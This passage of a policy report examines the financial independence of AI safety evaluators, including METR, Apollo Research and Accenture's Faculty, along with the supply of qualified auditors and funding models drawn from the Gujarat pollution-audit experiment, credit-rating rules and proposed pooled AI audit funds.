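METR's record is some evidence that an evaluator can criticize a lab without losing access. It criticized Anthropic's evidence in May, and Anthropic gave it more access in the autumn. In November it questioned whether the company had crossed its own warning threshold. But in both reviews METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. Nobody yet knows what would happen if an embedded evaluator concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, which is when the public most needs the evaluator to speak freely.

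Another reply is that removing a well-known evaluator would embarrass the developer. After Amodei's public promise, removing METR because of a critical report would attract far more attention than quietly letting a consultant's contract lapse. An evaluator's right to disclose restrictions on its work increases the embarrassment. Apollo calls its version "meta-transparency", which lets it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. A developer could still reduce access gradually, by answering fewer questions or choosing narrower topics, which would be harder for outsiders to notice.

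Contracts could make access more secure without any payment. A developer might guarantee access for two years and give up the right to end the agreement because of an unfavourable finding. Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer give embedded evaluators whatever they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it tell them the reason. They also want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter and take unresolved concerns to the board, and to government if other channels fail. Such terms would make it harder for developers to obstruct evaluators quietly, but developers could still refuse to agree to them unless evaluators had a legal right of access, as financial auditors do.

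Financial independence still matters when evaluators need a developer's permission for access. If Larkfield receives both a fee and permission from the same developer, a harsh report puts both at risk. Refusing the fee removes the financial pressure but does not weaken the pressure to keep access.

According to EconoTimes, Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A proposal that guaranteed evaluators' funding but let the companies decide how much access to give them would not address Gyges's objection.

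### Donors with shares in AI companies

An evaluator that refuses developers' money may still receive it indirectly through donors. Gyges traces one possible route to METR. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of AI safety work, and Gyges says its main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. METR later received $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation, and Gyges says Coefficient Giving had funded that programme. He suspects everyone understood from the start that the money would go to METR, but admits he cannot prove it.

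Open Philanthropy confirmed in a summary of its conflict-of-interest policy that many of its staff had close ties to organisations and communities that benefited from its grants. The claim about shares in Anthropic, however, rests on Gyges's account. METR names many of its donors but does not list their investments, so the list does not show how much of its money comes from people who would gain if Anthropic's value rose.

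METR's ban on donations from employees of frontier AI companies does not cover investors, who can have just as much to gain from a favourable report. Suppose an investor owns $500 million of a developer's shares and gives Larkfield $1 million a year. If a harsh report lowered the share price by 1%, the investor would lose $5 million, five times the annual donation.

But the investor would also have to influence the report, and a donor may have less opportunity to do that than a client. After every assessment, a developer decides whether to hire Larkfield again, while a foundation may give money for several years without ever discussing a particular report. The risk is greatest if one donor supplies most of the budget, or if the donor's staff are friends with people at the developer. Larkfield could reduce it by taking money from many donors, getting multi-year grants and publishing each large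 donor's AI holdings. Banning every donor with AI shares would be much harder, especially since many people own some through pension funds.

### Friendships and future employers

Gyges compares METR unfavourably with accountants because its staff have friends at AI companies and it shares offices with some of them. He writes that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone she was auditing would generally count as conflicted, and that the same history between the managers of the two organisations would also be a problem. He suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. This would be useful because METR could then show whether the ties affect the people who assess Anthropic or only their colleagues.

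Friendship could also explain METR's access. A developer may open its systems to people its employees already know and trust, whether or not it pays them. If so, a ban on payment would not reduce METR's access, but a strict ban on social ties might. An evaluator with no friends at the company would be more independent but might wait longer for access.

Job offers are a more direct financial tie than friendship, because the evaluator personally stands to gain. Bak-Coleman points out, citing METR's own disclosures, that one person involved in its November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there. On the AEF-1 checklist, evaluators report only whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so METR correctly answered "no". Bak-Coleman adds that a former OpenAI employee joined METR and was credited in a report that evaluated OpenAI, but that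 the report's checklist did not mention his recent job.

Scientific journals generally ask about the recent past too. Bak-Coleman cites PNAS, which counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission. A similar question for AI evaluators would be easy to add, and disclosure alone would not exclude anyone. Apollo Research goes further on one point by removing staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation under review, though a job they have not yet been offered may not count as a financial interest.

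Ties to a competitor can also bias an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now studying OpenAI's models. If Anthropic still owns the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not bar the work. Goodfire's incentive would be to find too many problems at OpenAI instead of too few. Similarly, when American heart specialists write treatment guidelines, a panel member with ties to a competing company may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects.

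Evaluators could adopt the same compromise for staff who are considering a job at the company they are assessing. Those staff could explain how the company's systems work, while colleagues who are not considering such a job decide the report's conclusions.

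## How many qualified AI evaluators would remain

A ban on developers' money would take little funding from the largest AI evaluators whose finances are public, but it would block much of the expansion companies have planned. METR and the British government's AISI both work without developers' fees. In September 2026, though, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Premise 3 of the Wall Street argument, that AI evaluation depends on a subsidy from developers, is therefore a weak description of the field today but a stronger forecast.

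### Who pays today's evaluators

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the organisations specialising in frontier AI safety evaluation employed only a few hundred people full-time. They put METR at 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. UK AISI had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

METR's website now lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy staff. According to Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a profile in a charity database, METR took in $13.6 million and spent $8.2 million in a recent year, and no single source provided half of the income. UK AISI's budget is roughly ten times METR's spending that year.

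None of the five degrees of independence forbids government money or ordinary donations, so both organisations would keep nearly all their income under the strictest rule. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, wrote in an earlier fundraising appeal that METR was open to donations from individual lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. However, METR's *Why donate?* now rules out all donations from employees of frontier developers.

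Donors can also provide large sums. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant that Coefficient Giving made in October 2026 to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress. That is almost three times METR's yearly spending. But an evaluator that relied on one such grant would depend on a donor instead of a client.

METR's clearest subsidy from developers is free computing. Gyges estimates that its free tokens are worth many millions of dollars, which is large compared with its yearly spending of $8.2 million. If a rule treated free tokens as money, METR would have to buy them or test less. A donor could help, as Coefficient Giving did when it gave Epoch AI $600,000 for computing in July 2026. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing and other infrastructure had at most partial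 independence.

Smaller evaluators may depend more on fees. Brundage and colleagues describe the field's income as a mix of philanthropy and payments from frontier developers but don't give the proportions. If most small specialist firms depend on fees, a strict independence rule could close many of them while the best-known evaluators stay in business.

### What Accenture adds, and what it sells

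Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the main example of a developer paying for evaluation on a large scale. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Its evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch models during training and question staff directly.

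Anthropic's $1 billion comes to $200 million a year, about 24 times METR's yearly spending. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year including computing and overheads, $200 million would pay for 400 people, perhaps as many as the whole specialist field employed in January. The real number could be much lower, because the two companies plan to spend the money on "building capacity", which may include software and training. Some of the new staff would also come from existing evaluators.

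Accenture does a lot of other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the companies formed a joint business group to help other firms adopt Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on them. TechInformed reports that Accenture will also offer Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to tens of thousands of its developers. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), no other customer uses the tool on such a scale.

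These ties could bias Faculty more than the fee does. If Faculty found Claude unsafe for business use, the finding would damage a product that Accenture's consultants help sell. But Anthropic might hesitate to dismiss Faculty over a critical report, because doing so could offend Accenture, a valuable customer. A small evaluator that depended on the contract would have less freedom to be blunt.

Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). On the FDA's committees, experts with ties to several competing companies did not favour the company under review. Accenture likewise has little reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, but it has a reason to play down problems that their models share, because it earns money when businesses adopt AI from any developer.

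A cap on the share of income from one client would not cover these ties. Accenture's annual revenue is in the tens of billions of dollars, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be far below the 10% threshold common in other fields. An evaluator with $8 million in annual income would exceed that threshold with a single $1 million contract.

Stanciuc reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly but has said the money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not exist yet. The statement is somewhat credible because it counts against Anthropic's own arrangement, but it costs Anthropic little until someone sets up a fund and asks the company to contribute.

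Anthropic pays a direct fee, whereas banks paid for stock research out of other income. Accenture's own $1 billion looks more like the banks' cross-subsidy, since Accenture presumably expects a return on it, either from later evaluation fees or from clients who feel safer buying Claude. A ban on other business would make Accenture choose between evaluating Anthropic and selling Claude, and with 30,000 staff to train, it would probably keep selling.

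Other large professional firms could face the same choice. Anthropic's *PwC is deploying Claude to build technology, execute deals* (2026) announces a wider alliance with PwC, one of the four largest accounting firms. Firms of this size could recruit and train evaluators quickly, but developers also want them as sales partners. A developer could keep at least one of them free of other contracts, as some listed companies do so that they can change auditors.

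### Why experts are scarce

Even a well-funded evaluator needs people who know how frontier models fail. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* says the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and the evaluators developers hire. Some overlap is hard to avoid, since developers build the systems that evaluators need to understand.

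People who leave a developer often keep shares in it, so an equity ban disproportionately excludes those with inside experience. How many people it excludes depends on its scope. The *Key Institutional Considerations* paper endorses a rule that would bar people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly own its shares. Suppose 20 of 200 evaluators own shares in OpenAI and another 20 own shares in Anthropic. Under this rule, 180 people could still evaluate each company. If the rule barred anyone with shares in any developer, only 160 could evaluate either company.

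Selling the shares would solve the problem, but Brundage and colleagues note that former employees of private companies may be unable to sell at short notice. Selling is easier once a company is listed on a stock market. They also suggest that recent employees could work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks while someone else leads the audit. They acknowledge that this person might then lead in name only while the subcontractor does the real work.

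Pay is a separate obstacle. METR's founder wrote that METR competed directly with developers for staff, and that fundraising limited its recruitment because AI companies' pay was "skyrocketing". Brundage and colleagues list governments' inability to match private salaries among the weaknesses of public oversight. A ban on client fees would make hiring harder for any evaluator that could not replace the income. The ban might help METR slightly by stopping Accenture from using Anthropic's money to hire the same people, but developers would still be bidding for them.

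Critics also object that the available experts think alike. The *Key Institutional Considerations* paper cites work by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who warn of a "monoculture" in which evaluators and developers' staff share social circles and ideas about which AI risks matter. If so, evaluators might examine a few risks thoroughly and overlook others, even without a financial incentive to do so.

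Existing evaluations do concentrate on a few catastrophic risks, which fits this charge, but laws and company policies also direct evaluators towards those risks. Brundage and colleagues note that the California and New York safety laws do not cover emotional dependence on AI and similar social harms. An evaluator hired to check compliance with these laws would have little reason to study those harms, whatever its staff believed.

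A ban on developers' money might narrow the field's outlook and would not broaden it. The remaining evaluators would rely mainly on governments and a few donors, some of whom already fund much of AI safety research. The field would lose Accenture and its knowledge of how ordinary businesses use AI. Donors could offset this by paying for teams with other backgrounds. The *Key Institutional Considerations* paper gives the example of accessibility testing, where disabled people and disability rights advocates would join the evaluators.

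### How many audits the law may require

The Illinois Act requires an audit every year from 2028. The FRONTIER Act, if Congress passed it, would add assessments every six months for the largest developers. Nobody has published a definitive list of the companies the two acts would cover, so the following estimate assumes that eight developers are large enough to fall under the Illinois Act and that six of them would also need the federal assessments.

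Illinois alone would then require 8 audits a year. The federal bill would add 12 assessments, for a total of 20 if one compliance audit satisfied both laws. The number of people needed to do this work depends on how thorough each audit is.

Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI takes six people four months, or two staff-years. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their second assurance level, which lasts months and draws mainly on direct evidence, might cost $1 million or more. At $500,000 per staff-year, $1 million would also pay for two staff-years. But Apollo is studying only whether models might undermine OpenAI's control. An audit that also covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and the theft of models might need five staff-years or more.

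### An illustration of capacity under each rule

The evaluators in this example are invented. There are 200 of them outside government, in four groups:

- 60 work for nonprofits that live on donations.
- 40 work for specialist firms that developers pay only for evaluations.
- 30 work for specialist firms that also sell developers other products, as Larkfield does.
- 70 work for large professional firms that also help businesses adopt the developers' models.

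We assume that nobody takes fees that depend on audit results. We also assume that, for any given audit, a tenth of the people in each group own shares in the developer, so an equity ban would exclude them, and that everyone spends half their time on audits and the rest on research, building tests and administration. With *N* eligible people and *s* staff-years per audit, the field can complete *N* / 2*s* audits a year. The table rounds the audit totals down, and each rule in it includes the ones above.

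| Rule | Eligible people | Staff-years for audits | Audits at 2 staff-years | Audits at 5 staff-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fee that depends on the result | 200 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| No equity in the client | 180 | 90 | 45 | 18 |
| No other business with the client | 90 | 45 | 22 | 9 |
| No choice of evaluator by the client | 90 | 45 | 22 | 9 |
| No money from the client | 54 | 27 | 13 | 5 |

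If each audit takes two staff-years, the field could complete the eight Illinois audits under any of the rules. Only the ban on client money would leave it short of the 20 audits that Illinois and Congress together might require. If each audit takes five staff-years, that ban would leave too few people even for the Illinois audits, and only the weakest rule would allow all 20.

The required depth of each audit affects capacity more than any single tightening of the independence rules. Raising the requirement from two staff-years to five cuts capacity by 60%, while banning other business cuts it by half and banning client money cuts it by another 40%. Legislators who worry that strict independence would leave too few auditors should therefore worry at least as much about how much work they require for each audit.

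This example assumes that a regulator or another body is ready to assign the work, so taking away the client's choice of evaluator excludes nobody. Without such a body, nobody could carry out an audit that met the rule.

The ban on client money removes so many evaluators partly because the example includes no replacement funding. The 36 eligible people at fee-funded firms would still have their skills and could return if somebody else paid them. Paying them $500,000 each would cost $18 million a year, less than Epoch AI's grant in October.

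Accenture's plans could change the results considerably. If large professional firms added 400 evaluators, the equity ban would leave 540 eligible people and the ban on other business would still leave 90. The ban on other business would then exclude five-sixths of the pool instead of half. But if 20 of the 400 came from donor-funded nonprofits, the number eligible under the strictest rule would fall from 54 to 36. Developers' money can increase the total number of evaluators while reducing the number with no financial ties.

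A common deadline could also cause a shortage even if there are enough evaluators over the whole year. If all eight developers wanted two-staff-year audits in the first three months of 2028, they would need 64 people working full-time, but the strictest rule would leave 54. Those 54 could also lack needed specialists, such as someone who knows enough biology to judge a test for weapons risks.

### Time, staff and risks left unexamined

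A field short of evaluators can complete the same number of audits by doing less work on each. In the illustration, 20 compulsory audits would get five staff-years each under the weakest rule and 1.35 under the strictest, but official statistics would show full coverage in both cases. Europe's first audits of online platforms also combined full coverage with little depth.

Brundage and colleagues report that AI evaluators seldom get more than a few weeks to test a model and often get only days, while certification in aviation takes months. Evaluators lose some of that time to technical problems, such as interface faults that appear only after hours of testing. A developer may also update the model during the test, which can invalidate earlier results. A ban on fees would not lengthen these already short periods, because developers decide when to share a model and when to release it.

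Staffing limits depth too. METR's six-person team inside Anthropic equals about a quarter of the technical staff METR names. To place six people at each of eight developers, it would need 48. Even if METR took no client money and had excellent access, it could do this kind of work at only a few companies.

Brundage and colleagues explain that a narrow audit may correctly find that a company's best-known chatbot is well protected but overlook a riskier system that only employees use. Tests of single conversations can also miss attackers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts and spread them across several accounts. Brundage and colleagues also knew of no Chinese model that outsiders had tested before its release.

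More time and staff change what an auditor can conclude. After three weeks with a model, an auditor might report finding no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That could be true even if the company had ignored its rules for releasing the model. After several months, an auditor could repeat the company's tests and confirm that staff had followed those rules.

Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels require more financial independence for deeper audits. The audited company may pay for lighter audits, but someone else must fund the third level, which involves several years of continuous work with full access to all models. Such audits would cost millions of dollars a year, so the audits that most need outside money are also the most expensive.

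### Would a ban bring in newcomers?

The capacity table treats the number of evaluators as fixed. Supporters of strict rules can reply that developers' funding of cheaper or more lenient evaluators keeps newcomers out.

A consulting firm can offer audits below cost to win other work from the developer, as American accounting firms reportedly did before the consulting ban. A newcomer that sells only audits would lose money at that price. If the law required an audit but banned auditors from doing other business with the developer, the consulting firm would have to drop either the audit or the consulting. If it dropped the audit, the developer would have to pay another auditor the full cost, and the newcomer could compete.

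Leniency can also keep newcomers out, since a strict newcomer may lose work to a more lenient rival even at the same price. Having a regulator assign the work would remove that disadvantage, but banning evaluators from other business would not, because the developer could still hire the most lenient one.

The reply is much weaker for a ban on client money, because the ban would also stop newcomers from being paid by clients. They would enter only if somebody else paid. Europe's device reviewers grew in number under strict conflict-of-interest rules, but manufacturers were still paying for the reviews.

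In the illustration, the ban on other business leaves 90 eligible people, but 20 audits at five staff-years each would require 200. The other 110 would have to be newcomers, who would be less experienced than many of the people they replaced.

Some obstacles would remain under any payment rule. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors have far less money than developers and might refuse to audit the riskiest systems for fear of being sued. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has enough computing power. A ban that also covered free tokens would hurt such newcomers more than it would hurt METR, whose donors might pay for them.

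Buyers would also need a way to recognise competent newcomers. The *Key Institutional Considerations* paper notes that no institutions yet exist to certify AI evaluators. It suggests borrowing a method from forensic laboratories, which mix test cases into routine work without telling staff which cases are tests. A new firm could then prove its skill without years of contracts with developers.

Universities are the most obvious source of new evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose training graduate students and other academics, many of whom already have the technical skills and could use the income. Some of them will hope for jobs at the companies they evaluate, and a ban on fees would not remove that conflict of interest.

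## Paying evaluators through a fund or a regulator

Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat filed far fewer false reports after researchers assigned them to factories at random and paid them from a central fund. The number of audits held roughly steady, and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution. These results are the best evidence against premise 5 of the Wall Street argument, that no other funding or legal right would fill the gap left by a strict independence rule. But the factories already had a legal duty to submit an audit. US regulators let credit raters see information about deals that nobody had hired them to rate, but arranged no pay for the work, and very few raters seem to have used this access.

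### The Gujarat experiment

The High Court of Gujarat introduced private pollution audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire and pay an auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

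The safeguards did not work well. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were probably making up some of their measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial of a different system, which they ran with the regulator. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

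1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. A central fund, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This covered the cost of measuring pollution and left a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

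Plants under the new system neither chose nor paid their auditors, as the two strictest degrees of financial independence require.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of dust readings at these plants as above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal under the old system and about 5% under the new one.

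Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the fund paid them. Better auditors joining the new system therefore cannot explain the whole difference.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below plants under the old system about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network J-PAL, puts the fall at 28%. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system raise that group's average. Capping the highest 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate.

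The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, but the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. How the regulator enforced the limit probably explains both results. It warned of closure or ordered the power cut off in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was only slightly over. Honest AI audits might likewise change little if developers expect only a small penalty for a bad result.

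### Which part of the package worked?

The researchers introduced random assignment, the fund, the higher fee and the repeat checks together at the same plants, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. An auditor assigned at the old price could not have afforded to take the measurements. With a higher fee but no checks, auditors could have kept the extra money and continued to invent numbers. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency, even with some checking.

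The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. Audit firms also reported more accurately at plants under the old system soon after colleges had checked one of their clients. Duflo and colleagues treat this finding as tentative. If it is right, checking can improve audits even when the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

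The checks and the bonus would be hard to copy in AI. A college can measure the same chimney again ten days later and expect a similar reading. A second AI evaluator can repeat a test of whether a model finds software flaws, but cannot so easily repeat a judgment about whether the model would deceive its developer. For such judgments, a bonus for agreeing with the second evaluator might reward conventional opinions instead of accurate ones. An AI fund that copied only the pooled payment would lack parts of the package that may have produced much of the improvement.

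### Were there enough auditors?

The new system did not reduce coverage. In the first year, 70% of plants under the new system submitted an audit, compared with 74% under the old one. In the second year, the figures were 70% and 64%. Both differences could be due to chance. More auditors volunteered each year than the researchers needed. Audit depth probably improved, since the fee now paid for real measurements.

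The Gujarat fund had an easier task than a fund for AI audits would have. The state already had certified auditors, and the fund offered them nearly twice the usual price. It did not have to train a new profession or compete with technology companies for staff. The experiment therefore shows that paying auditors from a fund can preserve coverage when the experts already exist and the fee covers their costs.

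The extra auditing and pollution control cost about $1,300 per plant. Duflo and colleagues put the benefits at $7,300, but this figure depends on strong assumptions about how much harm pollution does. They also warn that two years may be too short a test, because the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors they check.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors with plants, so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed cost. 3ie, which supported the study, reports that the official scheme cited the study's findings.

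India has since gone further on legal access. National rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require that auditors be assigned at random. When a government body assigns the audit, the auditor may enter the site, take samples and obtain any relevant documents. This right comes from the government assignment and does not depend on who pays the auditor. The rules leave the question of who pays to later guidelines.

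### Credit ratings: access without pay

A bank that sells securities backed by mortgages usually pays a credit rating agency to grade them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that disliked one agency's grade could go to another, and agencies gave top grades to securities backed by risky loans. In 2010 Congress considered taking the choice of agency away from the banks.

The result was the Franken Amendment, which required the SEC to study a system for having a public body or industry regulator assign raters to structured finance products (securities built from pools of loans). The SEC then had to introduce the system unless it decided that an alternative would serve investors better, according to the law firm Chapman's summary, *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*.

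The SEC sent its study to Congress in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, the study compared assignment with changing an existing disclosure rule and with paying raters in ways that reward accuracy. It recommended only a roundtable where supporters and critics could discuss all three options. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) also reports that staff wanted more research before a decision.

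No assignment system followed, and in 2024 the SEC still described issuers and underwriters as hiring their own raters. The immediate reason was that Congress had allowed the SEC not to create one, and the SEC's staff were not convinced enough to recommend a rule. Because nobody tried assignment, the episode is little evidence of whether it would have worked, but it does show that a law can call for independent assignment and still not bring it about.

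The existing disclosure rule, Rule 17g-5, gave unhired raters access instead. Since June 2010, whoever arranges a deal has had to post everything it gives the hired rater on a password-protected website at the time it provides it. Other registered raters can use the site free of charge. The SEC hoped some would publish unsolicited ratings and so expose a hired rater that had been too generous. To stop raters from merely browsing, the rule requires heavy users of the sites to rate at least 10% of the securities they look up, according to the financial software company DFIN (2023).

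Probably very few unsolicited ratings followed, although there seems to be no official count. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* estimates that each year the rule covers about 1,480 new deals and costs the industry about $14 million. It gives no number of unsolicited ratings and refers only to their "potential issuance". An industry group said, in comments quoted in the SEC's *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2019), that very few unhired raters had asked for access. The group's members include issuers that must maintain the websites, so they had a reason to call the rule useless, but they would also know who had asked.

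The most likely explanation is that nobody paid for the work. A rater the issuer has not hired needs the same analysts as a hired one but receives no fee from it. The access may also have been too limited, since a rater reading a website cannot question the people who put the deal together.

A replacement for developers' fees has to provide both pay and access. If Illinois let any qualified evaluator read a developer's safety files, Larkfield would still need money to pay staff to read them. METR could use such a right because it has donors. Funding can also run out while access remains, as it did for independent stock researchers after banks no longer had to buy their work.

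### Levies, ordered reviews and joint funding

Some other industries pay for scrutiny without leaving everything to the company under review. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) draws on several of their methods.

Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, can order a "skilled person" review, in which an outside expert examines a firm that the regulator is worried about, at the firm's expense. Either the FCA or the firm appoints the expert, and the arrangement reaches the fourth degree of financial independence only when the FCA does. The FCA's authority backs the expert's access, since a firm that shut the expert out would be defying its regulator. An AI regulator with this power could order a review after an incident without first building a large fund. But it would have to notice the problem first, and lawmakers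 would have to define what justifies a review.

The American audit regulator, the PCAOB, has a steadier income. Listed companies and brokers must pay it an annual fee, and it can take legal action against those that do not. The SEC approves its budget. The fee pays for the PCAOB's own inspectors, who choose which audits to check and examine the auditor's work. Copying only this fee would provide a well-funded inspector of AI evaluators but leave the evaluators dependent on developers, just as Sarbanes-Oxley left auditors dependent on their clients' fees.

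The Health Effects Institute, which studies how air pollution harms health, receives money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and carmakers. Because both fund it, neither government nor industry has sole control of its income. Research and review committees, independent of the sponsors and of each other, assess its projects. But the institute can study air pollution without seeing carmakers' secrets, so it is a better model for developing shared AI tests than for inspecting a developer's internal systems.

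| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Central research fund | Researchers, by lottery | Site visits for a compulsory audit |
| Rule 17g-5 | Nobody pays unhired raters | Raters volunteer | Information given to the hired rater |
| Skilled person review | Firm under review | FCA or the firm | Backed by the FCA's authority |
| PCAOB inspections | Levy on listed companies and brokers | PCAOB uses its own inspectors | The auditor's work |
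| Health Effects Institute | Government and carmakers | Independent committees oversee projects | No special right to company secrets |

None of these arrangements combines pooled payment, outside choice of evaluator and deep access to a company's secrets. The Gujarat experiment comes closest, but measuring waste water takes far less access than examining how a developer trains its models.

### An AI fund, step by step

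The *Key Institutional Considerations* paper proposes a compulsory fund that would try to combine all three:

1. **Fee.** A law makes companies pay in advance. The amount depends on the expected work, including how complex the assessment is and how much access it needs, with a sliding scale for different companies.
2. **Administrator.** A separately governed administrator collects the money. Neither companies nor evaluators help govern it. A public body approves its budget and fees, and an outside auditor checks its accounts each year.
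3. **Assignment.** Approved evaluators bid for the work with a plan that names the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee rejects inadequate bids before it compares prices. The company can object to an evaluator's conflicts or qualifications, but it cannot pick a replacement.
4. **Payment.** The administrator pays when the evaluator completes agreed stages of the work. The evaluator earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.
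5. **Reserve.** The fund keeps money for investigating incidents and repeating tests. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto its use.
6. **Disputes.** If a company refuses to supply information, it can propose an alternative, and an arbitration body makes a binding decision. A panel of other evaluators, which the reserve pays for, reviews disputes about findings.

If important information is still missing, the evaluator can report that the evidence is insufficient. A company therefore could not get a good result by withholding documents.

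Central assignment could also make better use of a small workforce. The paper proposes banning evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. If the ban also covered products, Larkfield could not assess the developer that buys its monitoring tool. But the committee could assign Larkfield to a rival developer and assign that rival's usual evaluator to Larkfield's customer.

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a simpler, voluntary fund in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. They drew on the example of an association that German business owners set up to inspect steam boilers after a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865. Leading AI companies would each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that this would come to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select and pay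 the evaluators, and rotate them after a set period. Evaluators would also have a protected way to report interference.

The voluntary fund would be quicker to set up because it needs no new law. Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled or government funding. The fund would make an evaluator's payment depend less on any single report. But it would not fully meet the fifth degree of independence, because a company that disliked a report could stop contributing, which would withhold money from the evaluators as a group.

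It also could not force a developer to open its systems. Koivula and Tlaie suggest secure test environments and encrypted analysis to protect secrets, which might make companies more willing to give access. Binding arbitration under the compulsory proposal would be a stronger remedy, but only if legislators pass the law it requires.

### How a fund could fail

A fund could take too long to choose an evaluator. Leading labs release a new model about every two months on average, according to the *Key Institutional Considerations* paper. Suppose the fund takes three weeks to collect bids, two to judge them, two to check the winner's security and one to hear the developer's objections. Larkfield could then start work after eight weeks, just as the developer replaces the model. The administrator could avoid this by assigning Larkfield to a developer for two years instead of to a single model.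 Duflo and colleagues make a similar suggestion for financial audits, where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. But longer assignments also give the evaluator and the developer more time to become friends, which could weaken the evaluator's independence.

Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because every auditor took the same standard measurements. AI evaluators are much less interchangeable. If only three of the 12 evaluators on a list can test whether a model can help someone build biological weapons, a lottery among all 12 would pick a suitable one only a quarter of the time. The lottery could be limited to those three, but the developer would then know the candidates and could offer all of them other business. A ban on such business would therefore still matter under a pooled fund.

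The compulsory proposal has a committee choose evaluators, which should match skills better than a lottery would. However, developers and evaluators will try to influence the committee. Its members would serve fixed terms and step aside when they had a conflict of interest, but they might come from the same small circle of experts as the developers and evaluators. As a compromise, the committee could decide which evaluators are qualified, and a lottery could choose among them.

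The total cost looks manageable. In the last section's illustration, 20 audits a year, each taking five staff-years at $500,000 per staff-year, would cost $50 million. Eight developers each paying the $10 million minimum under the voluntary plan would provide $80 million, enough to cover the audits and leave $30 million for administration, training and repeat tests.

Setting each company's share would be harder. A fee based on capital spending is simple and grows with the industry. But a developer that rents computing power may pay much less than an equally large rival that builds its own data centres, because it may report much less capital spending. Companies could also argue about which spending counts as AI. A fee based on the expected amount of evaluation work avoids these problems, but someone has to predict that amount, and developers would have a reason to call their systems simple.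 If the fee is too low, evaluators may skip the costly parts of the job, as Gujarat's auditors did.

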